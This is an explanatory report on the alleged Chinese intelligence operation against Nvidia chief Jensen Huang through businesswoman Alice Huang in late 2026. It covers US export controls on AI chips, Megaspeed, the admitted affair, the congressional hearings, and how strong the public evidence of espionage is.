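# The alleged Chinese intelligence operation against Nvidia's Jensen Huang (October to December 2026)

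## Nvidia, the limits on selling AI chips to China, and the course of events

The alleged Chinese intelligence operation against Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, became public on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who knew him, was an intelligence asset of Beijing. An asset gives a spy service information, access or influence without being one of its officers. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. She was also under scrutiny for possibly steering advanced chips to China, according to *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's story. Nobody has proved the allegation that she was a spy in public, and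 The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) reports that China's government has denied it. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang told the US Senate that he did not believe she was a spy while he dealt with her.

Jensen Huang admitted extramarital affairs and resigned over the scandal on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. One of the affairs was with Alice Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). In early December, members of both houses of Congress questioned him. They were more interested in what Nvidia sells than in his marriage. The US government has tried since 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of Chinese hands, and Jensen Huang has argued for years for looser limits. If the officials are right about Alice Huang, a Chinese intelligence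 service had access to one of the people with the most influence over where those chips go.

### What an AI chip does

A computer stores an AI model as a very long list of numbers. To produce each word of an answer, it converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the numbers in the model and adds up the results. A large model can require hundreds of billions of multiplications per word, most of which can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor has at most a few hundred fast cores, each working through its instructions largely in sequence. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Nvidia first built GPUs to draw video games, where every dot on the screen needs much the same calculation, and the same hardware suits neural networks.

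Training sets the model's numbers. The computer runs the model on a piece of text, measures how far its prediction missed, shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers spread the job over tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes much less arithmetic, but the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's numbers from memory, so memory speed often determines how fast the model runs. A chip can therefore be weak for training but still quite good for inference, which became important once Nvidia began to design chips for the Chinese market.

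Other companies also make AI chips, including AMD and Google in the United States and Huawei in China. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from its chips' speed and partly from the software and hardware it offers with them. Programmers have written for its CUDA software since the late 2000s, and developers who switch to another company's chips have to adapt and retune much of their code. Nvidia also sells networking equipment and, increasingly, whole machines. Its newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs in one rack. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips, and much of Nvidia's output goes to other firms before it reaches a data centre, so a chip may change hands more than once between Nvidia and its users. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia sells to computer companies that do the assembly, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*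 (2026).

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres, the business that includes AI chips, brought in $107.6 billion of that revenue, a share that Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put at about 93 per cent. The company forecast total revenue of roughly $130 billion for the following quarter.

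### How the export controls work

US export controls work mainly through licences rather than outright bans. A seller needs a licence for certain goods, destinations, buyers and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and administers the rules, can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Its decision depends largely on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open.

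Whether a chip falls under the controls depends mainly on its computing power. The bureau measures this as total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800.

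Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on where the goods are delivered and where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence, just as its parent in Beijing would. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The bureau can also put a named company on its Entity List, after which anyone who wants to sell that company US-controlled goods needs a licence. It added Megaspeed and six other firms on 23 November, with a presumption of denial for licence applications, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) sets out.

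The controls on advanced chips date from October 2022. A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes their growth since then as progressive but "in fits and starts". The most ambitious version was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next year and a half the rule remained formally in place but unenforced, with no finished replacement. In practice, a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia without a Chinese parent company could obtain Nvidia's best chips without the licence that a Chinese buyer needed.

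That changed on 19 November 2026, in the middle of the affair, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (The text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order prescribes the term.) The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and adds two controls that bear on this case.

One of them concerns offshore rental, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a data centre abroad over the internet. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s at 15,800 each, a small installation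 by industry standards. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so the rule does not by itself settle whether those rentals broke the law.

The other new control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security picked these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted from their declared buyer or place to one that the rules forbid. Buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. Both controls took effect immediately, but the bureau may still revise them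 and is accepting comments until January 2027.

### What Nvidia could sell to China: H20, H200 and Blackwell

Three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips are relevant here. Hopper includes the H20 and the H200, Blackwell is its successor, and Rubin began shipping in 2026.

The H20 exists because of the export controls. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by making versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. After the US government restricted those versions too in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, a Hopper chip with roughly a seventh of the H200's computing power but fast memory, which made it poor for training and useful for inference. The H20 scored under the threshold, but in April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it. In August 2025 the government agreed to issue licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales, and Beijing then discouraged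 Chinese companies from buying the chip.

Allowing H200 sales was a much larger concession. In late 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the chip. In January 2026 the government began to review applications individually, subject to security conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. The government later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

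Reuters reports that the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff on chips that enter the United States before they go on to China. The October summary of the Times report loosely calls this a 25 per cent stake in the chips, under a deal that Jensen Huang negotiated with Trump. The chips are made in Taiwan, and a likely reason for sending them through the United States is that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, while a tariff on imports raises the same money.

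Trump excluded Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips when he announced the H200 decision, and US rules still kept Nvidia's best chips out of China in November 2026, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). By then the H200 was two generations old, and a Chinese company that wanted to use the newer chips lawfully had to rent capacity abroad.

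A sale required Chinese approval as well as an American licence. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that in July 2026 the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries remained negligible. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import the first H200s under licences it granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to people who spoke to Reuters, and some 600,000 more H200s sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. The usual explanation is an industrial policy of making Chinese companies less dependent on American technology,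 even though they are short of computing power. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo made the same point in the company's defence, telling The New York Times, as quoted by TechSpot, that Beijing has "consistently promoted its own domestic alternatives" and strictly limited imports.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, but was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her statement covered licensed Hopper products in general, which would include the H20 as well as the H200. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since it would work out at $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia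 booked most of those chips in other quarters, or it had not yet booked them as sales, or the count is wrong.

As of late November 2026, the United States allowed H200 sales to China with a licence and a 25 per cent charge, but China admitted the chip only in small lots and Nvidia had stopped shipping it. Chinese buyers still could not buy Blackwell or Rubin chips, and large-scale rental of such chips abroad now also required a licence.

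### The people and bodies

- Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia 33 years ago and leads it as president and chief executive; he is an ally of Trump.
- Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and a former chief executive of Megaspeed, which says that she left in August 2025.
- Megaspeed is a cloud company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips from data centres in Southeast Asia, with Alibaba among its customers; it denies wrongdoing.
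- The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence service, for which US officials believe Alice Huang gathered information.
- Nvidia's board of directors opened an inquiry into the reports, accepted Jensen Huang's resignation and later reversed it; Harvey C. Jones, an investor, became its first chairman on the day of the resignation.
- Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, ran the company in the interval.
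- The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, administers the export controls and opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024; the Justice Department now leads the criminal side of it.
- The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China interviewed Jensen Huang behind closed doors.
- The Senate Banking Committee, whose remit includes export controls, questioned him in public; Tim Scott, a Republican, chairs it, and Elizabeth Warren is its senior Democrat.

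### Events from 29 October to early December 2026

The first report came in October, but most of the affair unfolded in November. The Associated Press account *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) gives the sequence of events from Huang's resignation to his return.

- 29 October: The New York Times reports that US officials have concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang.
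- 29 October: Jensen Huang calls Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual" in an interview that *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) relates.
- 6 November: The New York Times links the alleged operation to the Ministry of State Security, and the Republican leaders of three House committees seek a closed-door briefing from Jensen Huang.
- 8 November: Jensen Huang admits that he was unfaithful to his wife, and Nvidia's board announces an independent investigation, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026).
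- By 10 November: Trump says that the FBI is investigating.
- 11 November: News reports allege that Jensen Huang also had an affair with an Nvidia employee who reported to him.
- 12 November: The Business Times reports that Alice Huang is in Beijing.
- 12 November: Jensen Huang resigns; Kress becomes interim chief executive and Jones chairman.
- 13 November: A petition to reinstate him, "Stand with Jensen", begins to circulate.
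- 16 November: Trump says he "would certainly not mind" if Jensen Huang returned.
- 17 November: The Commerce and Justice departments issue a joint statement on their investigation of Megaspeed.
- 17 November: Nvidia publishes its quarterly results, and Kress says that licensed shipments to China have stopped.
- 17 November: Nvidia's board rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return.
- 19 November: The new export rule on remote access and on five additional countries takes effect.
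- 23 November: The board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang, as Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports.
- 23 November: The Commerce Department files the rule that adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.
- 24 November: Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says that investigations into Megaspeed are continuing.
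- 1 December: Members of two House committees interview Jensen Huang in private.
- 2 December: The same House members interview Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter.
- 2 December: Jensen Huang makes an unscheduled appearance at Nvidia's developer conference in Washington, as Betz (2026), in *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia developer conference*, reports.
- 3 December: Jensen Huang testifies in public before the Senate Banking Committee for three hours.
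- 3 December: Trump writes during the hearing that the federal investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise".
- 17 December (scheduled): Lutnick appears before the Senate Banking Committee.

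## The claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence

US intelligence agencies regard Alice Huang as an asset of China's Ministry of State Security, according to people who spoke to The New York Times on condition of anonymity. "Asset" can mean several different relationships with a spy service, and evidence that would prove one might not prove another.

### What counts as an asset

In the strict sense, an intelligence asset is someone who knowingly helps a spy service, usually at the request of one of its officers. An officer is an employee whom the service trains and pays, and may place in an ordinary company as cover. Officials often use "asset" more loosely. In *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang*, Tatlow (2026) writes that it can mean an officer under business cover, a willing recruit who takes orders, or a person the ministry draws in after a relationship has begun. Some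 American officials also speak of "unwitting" assets, who do not know whom they are helping.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the law penalises people who obstruct it. A Chinese executive questioned by an intelligence officer may therefore feel that she has little choice but to answer. If she then gathers information for the officer, she is still an asset in the strict sense, because the definition does not depend on her motive.

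To illustrate the differences, suppose a Chinese trader in aircraft engines has dinner with the head of a foreign engine maker, and a Chinese spy service later learns what the executive said.

| The trader's role | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The service employs the trader, and the trading firm is his cover. | Personnel or pay records; a defector's testimony |
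| Asset | An officer asks the trader to find out about the next engine. He agrees, raises it at dinner and reports back. | Instructions, followed by reports that answer them; payment or favours; hidden channels of communication |
| Businessperson under legal pressure | Two officials visit the trader after the dinner, remind him of the law and ask what he heard. He answers and does nothing more. | Contact that begins with an official demand; answers limited to what he already knew |
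| Unwitting contact | The trader gossips about the dinner with a friend from a trade association, who is really an officer. | Messages in which the officer hides his employer; no secrecy on the trader's side |

Investigators would need to know what the trader and the intelligence officer said to each other, and above all whether the officer asked for something that the trader then got. Proof that the two were in touch would not settle the question, because they are in touch in the last three cases as well.

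### What The New York Times reported

The New York Times had written about Alice Huang a year before the spying allegation. Its October 2025 article, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, described US scrutiny of Megaspeed's ties to China and reported that she was next to Jensen Huang at a bar in Taipei in June 2024.

The report of 29 October 2026 added that officials had concluded she was an asset. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), they believed she was passing information to Beijing, and surveillance of her had revealed a close relationship with Jensen Huang. The surveillance was continuing when the story appeared. The reporters relied on people briefed on it, who would not be named because the findings were classified, and on other officials, executives and analysts. They did not claim to know what she had passed on, and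 said it was unclear whether she was learning anything about Nvidia.

On 6 November the newspaper named the Ministry of State Security as the service behind the operation and called Alice Huang a spy, according to an extract in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026). Its sources were again people briefed on US surveillance. They said that the ministry had recruited her to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang, with the wider aims of learning more about American AI chips and possibly getting Nvidia to push for the sale of its most advanced chips to China. This is a stronger claim than the one in October, because a service can use an "asset" without that person's knowledge, but someone it has recruited for a purpose normally knows. The story also said that the surveillance was electronic and had lasted at least a year.

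News reports also describe a memo that circulated among US policymakers in spring 2026 and gave much the same account of her task: to learn about American chips and possibly to influence Jensen Huang. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received a government warning about the allegation. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) reports that a memo from Secretary of State Marco Rubio put the CIA's findings more strongly than the agency had. If that was the memo that circulated in spring, some of the officials who regard the case as settled may have read a firmer version of the claim than the CIA's analysts wrote.

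A third report, from 22 November, contains the most specific allegation so far and is reprinted in The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). People with knowledge of US intelligence reports said that Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of the ministry from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, and that the agencies had evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry. US officials were still trying to establish how far the pair's work with Chinese intelligence went and how long it had lasted.

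The dates matter because Alice Huang knew Jensen Huang long before spring 2025. She was photographed with him in 2024, and the technology publication The Information, which Tatlow cites, dates their acquaintance to 2023 at the latest. If her contacts with the officer began in 2025, the ministry probably took advantage of a connection she had already made. But 2025 may only be when the Americans began to listen. China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Taiwan began to monitor her in 2024 after guidance from the US government, so US officials were interested in her by then.

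Alice Huang could not easily have met an intelligence officer in China between June 2025 and February 2026, because Singapore held her passport while it looked into suspected false declarations involving Megaspeed. Unless the officer came to her, any contact in those months would have been by telephone or over the internet, where electronic surveillance works best.

### What the ministry would have wanted

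Peter Mattis heads the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. He began his career as a CIA counterintelligence analyst and co-wrote a reference book on Chinese espionage. He told Tatlow that the ministry comes from a tradition that "prizes getting inside an adversary's decision-making", a skill the Communist Party relied on during its rise to power. On that view, a chief executive who often talks to the American president is worth cultivating even if he reveals nothing about chips.

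Mattis considered three possibilities, and thought it least likely that Alice Huang was an officer. If she was, he said, the ministry had probably placed her at Megaspeed because it was using the company for its operations, and only later saw a chance to exploit Jensen Huang. The second possibility was that she was a willing recruit who acted on orders, and either the ministry steered her towards Jensen Huang or she saw the value of the connection herself. The third was that the ministry drew her in after the relationship had begun. The reported dates fit the third possibility best, but only if the Americans did not miss earlier contacts.

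The ministry is large and decentralised. US prosecutors describe a central headquarters with provincial departments and municipal bureaus, each of which can run operations abroad, so "recruited by the ministry" could mean recruited by a local office. According to *Woman Who Targeted Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was Recruited* (2026), the ministry took over more espionage work after the United States and China agreed in 2015 to curb cyber operations, and it now uses AI to choose and profile its targets. This background makes an operation against Nvidia's chief executive believable, but it does not show whether Alice Huang took part in one.

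### Her career and business connections

Alice Huang worked in television and finance before entering the chip business. She reportedly spent about four years as a journalist at Hunan TV and the state broadcaster CCTV and took a master's degree in media management at Hong Kong Baptist University. Around 2016 she became a fund manager at Hexi Investment, a private equity firm in Shanghai. *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman accused of spying* (2026), a Reuters profile carried by The Business Times, uses more than 30 financial records, corporate filings and company documents to confirm that she held senior posts at a Shanghai investment firm and later became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder.

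Hexi's founder, Kang Wei, was once a prominent stock market strategist and ran a mutual fund company in his early thirties, as Zhou (2026) recounts in *Alice Huang's Rise*. People often introduced him as Alice Huang's husband. Under him, Hexi moved from trading shares to buying control of listed companies, then into video games and data centres, often alongside the same group of investors. The games developer 7Road, one of the companies in this circle, bought a cloud business from Alice Huang in 2019. In March 2023, 7Road set up Megaspeed as a subsidiary in Singapore and then sold it to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company. That November, a company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, bought Megaspeed and Tan became chief executive, although Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

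On 6 November, The New York Times described a wider network of companies and investors around Shanghai and neighbouring Zhejiang province. They had used their ties to local officials in Shanghai to expand from mobile games into data centres. The newspaper also reported that money from the network had gone into a cybersecurity company that belongs to China Electronics Technology Group, a major Chinese supplier of military electronics.

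According to Stanciuc's *Alice Huang chip network* (2026), by 21 November the Financial Times and The New York Times had also traced the network to suppliers of China's armed forces. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) reports, from records that Reuters reviewed, that an arm of the state aviation and defence conglomerate AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to a company connected with Alice Huang's family or associates.

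Some of the links are remote. In 2021 Hexi, in which Alice Huang held a stake, bought 27 per cent of a data-centre developer. The developer owned 50.1 per cent of another company, whose main customer was the cloud business of Huawei, the Chinese technology group. Hexi's indirect share of that second company was about 13.5 per cent, and Alice Huang's was smaller. Hexi sold its holding in 2024.

State-owned defence groups in China have many commercial subsidiaries that take outside investment or lease equipment to private companies. Anyone who built data centres in Shanghai on this scale would probably have dealt with some of them. These connections would have made it easy for the ministry to find and approach Alice Huang, but they are not evidence that it did.

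Her business also gave her a reason to get close to Jensen Huang, whether or not she worked for Chinese intelligence. Her companies depended on Nvidia's chips, which were scarce. In early 2025 she and Kang tried to raise money for a data centre in South-east Asia and told potential investors that getting Nvidia's processors would not be a problem. China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026) takes this from the Financial Times, which spoke to two of the investors.

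### The denials, and the absence of charges

China's government calls the allegations smears, as it presumably would whether or not they were true.

Alice Huang appears not to have answered the claim herself. Tatlow tried to reach her through WeChat and Megaspeed, and Reuters could not find out where she was. She and Kang did not respond when The New York Times asked them for comment on 22 November. None of these outlets quotes a lawyer representing her. According to people who spoke to The Business Times, she lives in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials. That would fit equally well with her being a spy whom the ministry had brought home or a businesswoman who wanted to be out of reach of American prosecutors.

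Megaspeed denies wrongdoing over the chips, but in its first response to the spying allegation it neither defended Alice Huang nor accepted the allegation. It told The New York Times that its "current leadership" took the matter extremely seriously and had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The US Justice Department has not endorsed the claim, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that it had reached no conclusion on whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. This does not necessarily contradict the intelligence agencies, whose analysts judge what is probable. Prosecutors must prove a charge beyond reasonable doubt with evidence they can show in court, and they may drop a case rather than expose a secret source. Blanche also serves a president who has himself questioned the allegation.

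Reports from 22 to 25 November describe continuing investigations and the trade blacklisting of Megaspeed, but mention no criminal charge against Alice Huang. After its inquiry into the declarations, Singapore let her leave with a "stern warning" and barred her from returning. Its authorities have said the inquiry is separate from any espionage investigation.

### How strong the public evidence is

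The government has published none of the intelligence. It has not released any intercepted messages, the ministry officer's identity, or the shipping records said to document Alice Huang's and Kang's part in the network of companies. Nobody has had the opportunity to challenge the evidence on her behalf, as lawyers could for Xu Yanjun, a ministry officer whose public case Tatlow also describes. Xu posed as a representative of Chinese universities and invited engineers from GE Aviation and other firms to give talks in China. While the visitors were at dinner, his colleagues copied the computers in their hotel rooms. A GE employee who was cooperating with the FBI lured Xu to Belgium in 2018, and he was later extradited, tried and sentenced to 20 years in prison.

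The New York Times cites multiple sources, but they seem to be describing the same body of classified reporting. People who have read an intelligence report can confirm that it exists and what it contains, but they cannot independently confirm that it is right. Reuters tried to verify the allegation and could not. The sources may also have had their own reasons to talk, since many national security officials opposed the advanced chip sales to China that Jensen Huang had lobbied for. His allies have an interest in playing the matter down.

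The surveillance alone is weak evidence that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. US law lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without first persuading a judge that they are spies, so the surveillance may mean only that the agencies were interested in her.

The reported contact with a ministry officer is better evidence, because it is specific and covers about a year and a half. If the reports are accurate, she is also less likely to have been entirely unwitting, although an officer can hide his employer for a long time. But the ministry would have wanted to talk to her whether or not she had agreed to spy, because her company bought billions of dollars' worth of restricted American technology and rented it to Alibaba. Chinese law also obliged her to cooperate.

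The claim that she was a willing recruit therefore rests mainly on the anonymous sources' accounts of her recruitment and purpose. They have not described any specific instruction or payment she received, or any report she sent back. The public evidence makes it likely that she was in contact with Chinese intelligence, and plausible but unproved that she was working for it.

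## The relationship, and how Jensen Huang and Nvidia answered the reports

Jensen Huang admitted under oath on 1 December that he had an affair with Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026). He made the admission in a closed interview with House members, who released the transcript three days later. A month before the interview, Nvidia had described the relationship as ordinary contact between a chief executive and a customer.

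Much of the coverage ran four claims together: that the two met, that they were close, that they had an affair, and that the affair was a honeypot, an intelligence operation that uses a romantic or sexual relationship to gain access to a target. By 8 November, Jensen Huang had admitted being unfaithful but had not said with whom. That day, the headline of *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage* (Ma, 2026) already referred to his "affair with a suspected Chinese spy". *Nvidia's CEO and the Chinese Spy Honeytrap* (Cheng, 2026) followed a day later. By 10 November, the title of blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had an Affair With a Chinese Spy* (Mowshowitz, 2026), omitted the word "suspected". Huang's testimony now confirms the affair but cannot confirm that it was a honeypot.

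### Acquaintance, closeness and affair

Nobody disputes that the two met. Jensen Huang told the House members that they met at an event in Singapore in 2023, according to Outlook India's *‘I Made The First Move’*. Their best-known later meeting was at the Taipei bar in June 2024. Heer (2026), in *A Scandal at the Centre of the Economy*, quotes The New York Times's account that Jensen Huang was entertaining several of Nvidia's major Asian customers that evening, and that Alice Huang's company was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the next year. Taken alone, the evening fits Nvidia's account quite well, because suppliers do drink with their biggest customers.

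In May 2026 the short seller Culper wrote that Jensen Huang "seems to have a close relationship" with Alice Huang, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces. Culper bets that a company's share price will fall and then publishes its reasons, so it had a financial interest in the claim. It cited the Taipei evening and a dinner in May 2025, shortly after new US trade restrictions. A Megaspeed employee told Culper about Jensen Huang's visits to Megaspeed's facility, and a former Nvidia employee said that colleagues had speculated about how special the relationship was. Two evenings a year apart and speculation among colleagues are weak evidence. The New York Times's sources, who made the same claim on 29 October, had a stronger basis for it in the US surveillance of Alice Huang.

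In early November, the Financial Times went further and reported that US intelligence believed the relationship had been romantic, according to Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy*. When Jensen Huang admitted infidelity on 8 November, many readers and writers connected his admission to the reported relationship. *Sex, Spies and Semiconductors* (Blakeley, 2026) notes that he did not name the other person and says that the papers had identified her as Alice Huang. But it links for this to the 29 October article, which reported a claim of a "close relationship", not an affair.

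When Huang later testified, House members asked how the relationship had moved beyond business, and he replied, "I made the first move." According to Outlook India's summary of his account, the sexual relationship ended in 2025. In 2026 Nvidia's general counsel advised him to cut off contact with her because her company was under scrutiny, and he eventually did.

Alice Huang has given no public account, so the details rest on Jensen Huang's word. His word is good evidence on the main point because he was under oath, the admission damaged him, and it matched what people familiar with the surveillance had already told reporters. The details are less firm. *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) reports that the two committee chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" in the 253-page interview transcript, although the count covers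 every subject and not just the affair.

The affair would matter even if Alice Huang had never spoken to an intelligence officer. Mowshowitz points out that Jensen Huang knew she was a major customer, whatever else he knew or suspected about her. The two met in 2023 and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, so the affair probably overlapped with her time there. Nvidia's chips were scarce in those years, and a chief executive who is sleeping with a customer has a conflict of interest whenever his company decides who gets them. This does not show that Megaspeed received better treatment than other buyers, but it gave Nvidia's directors a reason to want to know about the affair. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not disclosed it to the board, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions at contentious Senate hearing* (2026).

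### Why the affair does not prove a honeypot

The honeypot claim has mostly spread through headlines. Tom's Hardware used the word in its headline on 7 November, but the article said it was unclear whether the Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang before she joined Megaspeed or after she already knew Jensen Huang through business. On 9 October 2025, Byron Wan had asked on X whether she was a "swallow", spy slang for a woman who seduces targets. Mowshowitz lists the post among the hints that people missed, although Wan was only asking a question.

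US officials allege more narrowly that the ministry recruited her to gather information and possibly to influence Jensen Huang. A honeypot would also require that the romance was part of the method.

Suppose the head of a drug company has an affair with a woman who distributes its medicines. She may be in love with him, or she may be hoping for a larger allocation of a scarce drug. An intelligence officer may also have asked her to start or continue the affair and report what she hears. The photographs, hotel bills and messages could look the same in every case, and so could a full confession from the executive. Only evidence from the officer's side, such as an instruction about the affair, would distinguish these cases. The executive cannot provide it, because the operation works only while he does not know about it.

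For the same reason, Jensen Huang's opinion of Alice Huang's motives is weak evidence either way. Senators from both parties ridiculed him for believing that she was not seeking to benefit from the affair, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties* (2026). Their scepticism is understandable, since her business depended on his products, but that is a commercial motive that does not require a spy service.

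The timing counts slightly against a planned seduction. The ministry would have had to instruct her before the affair began, but her reported contacts with a ministry officer started only in spring 2025, up to two years after she met Jensen Huang. His statement that he made the first move also counts against a planned seduction, but only slightly. A competent agent would let him believe that the affair was his idea, and he has an obvious interest in an account in which nobody set a trap for him.

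The ministry could instead have learned of an affair already under way and asked Alice Huang to use it. That would still be a honeypot, because the service would be exploiting a romantic relationship to reach its target, and this version fits the reported dates best. But it requires the affair to have overlapped with those contacts, which nobody has publicly established. The affair ended at some point in 2025, so the two may have coincided for months or not at all. Even after it ended, she would have had a personal connection to him that few others had, and the ministry might have valued that just as highly. Using a former lover's friendship is also espionage, though "honeypot" would describe it only loosely.

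An affair also gives anyone who knows about it some hold over a married executive, regardless of who arranged it. US security-clearance reviews ask about hidden personal conduct for this reason, and House members asked Jensen Huang whether he had violated the terms of his clearance. He repeatedly said that he did not recall, according to *What Jensen Huang told Nvidia event after 12-hour testimony to congress* (Gooding, 2026).

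The admission makes the anonymous officials more credible about the relationship itself, since they correctly said that the two were close while Nvidia played this down. Surveillance is good at showing who talks to whom and how intimately. It can reveal a purpose only if someone states it in an intercepted communication, and no such message is public. Heer is more cautious than most commentators about trusting intelligence leaks, but writes that the truth is "known with certainty only to her and her handlers", which assumes that she is a spy, since only a spy has handlers.

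### What Nvidia and Jensen Huang said, from October to December

Nvidia first treated the matter as customer relations. ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying, "Jensen's interactions with Ms. Huang are not unusual or unexpected." The spokesperson added that Jensen Huang talked with thousands of customer executives every year and that meeting them was part of a chief executive's job. According to TechSpot, company spokesman John Rizzo also called the meetings "not unusual". These statements did not deny that the two were close.

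In the statement, the spokesperson also implied that the lack of a warning from the US government was a reason not to worry, saying Nvidia was confident that "it would let us know" if it believed someone was a threat to American industry. Gooding recalls that Nvidia also said at this stage that it had no national security concerns.

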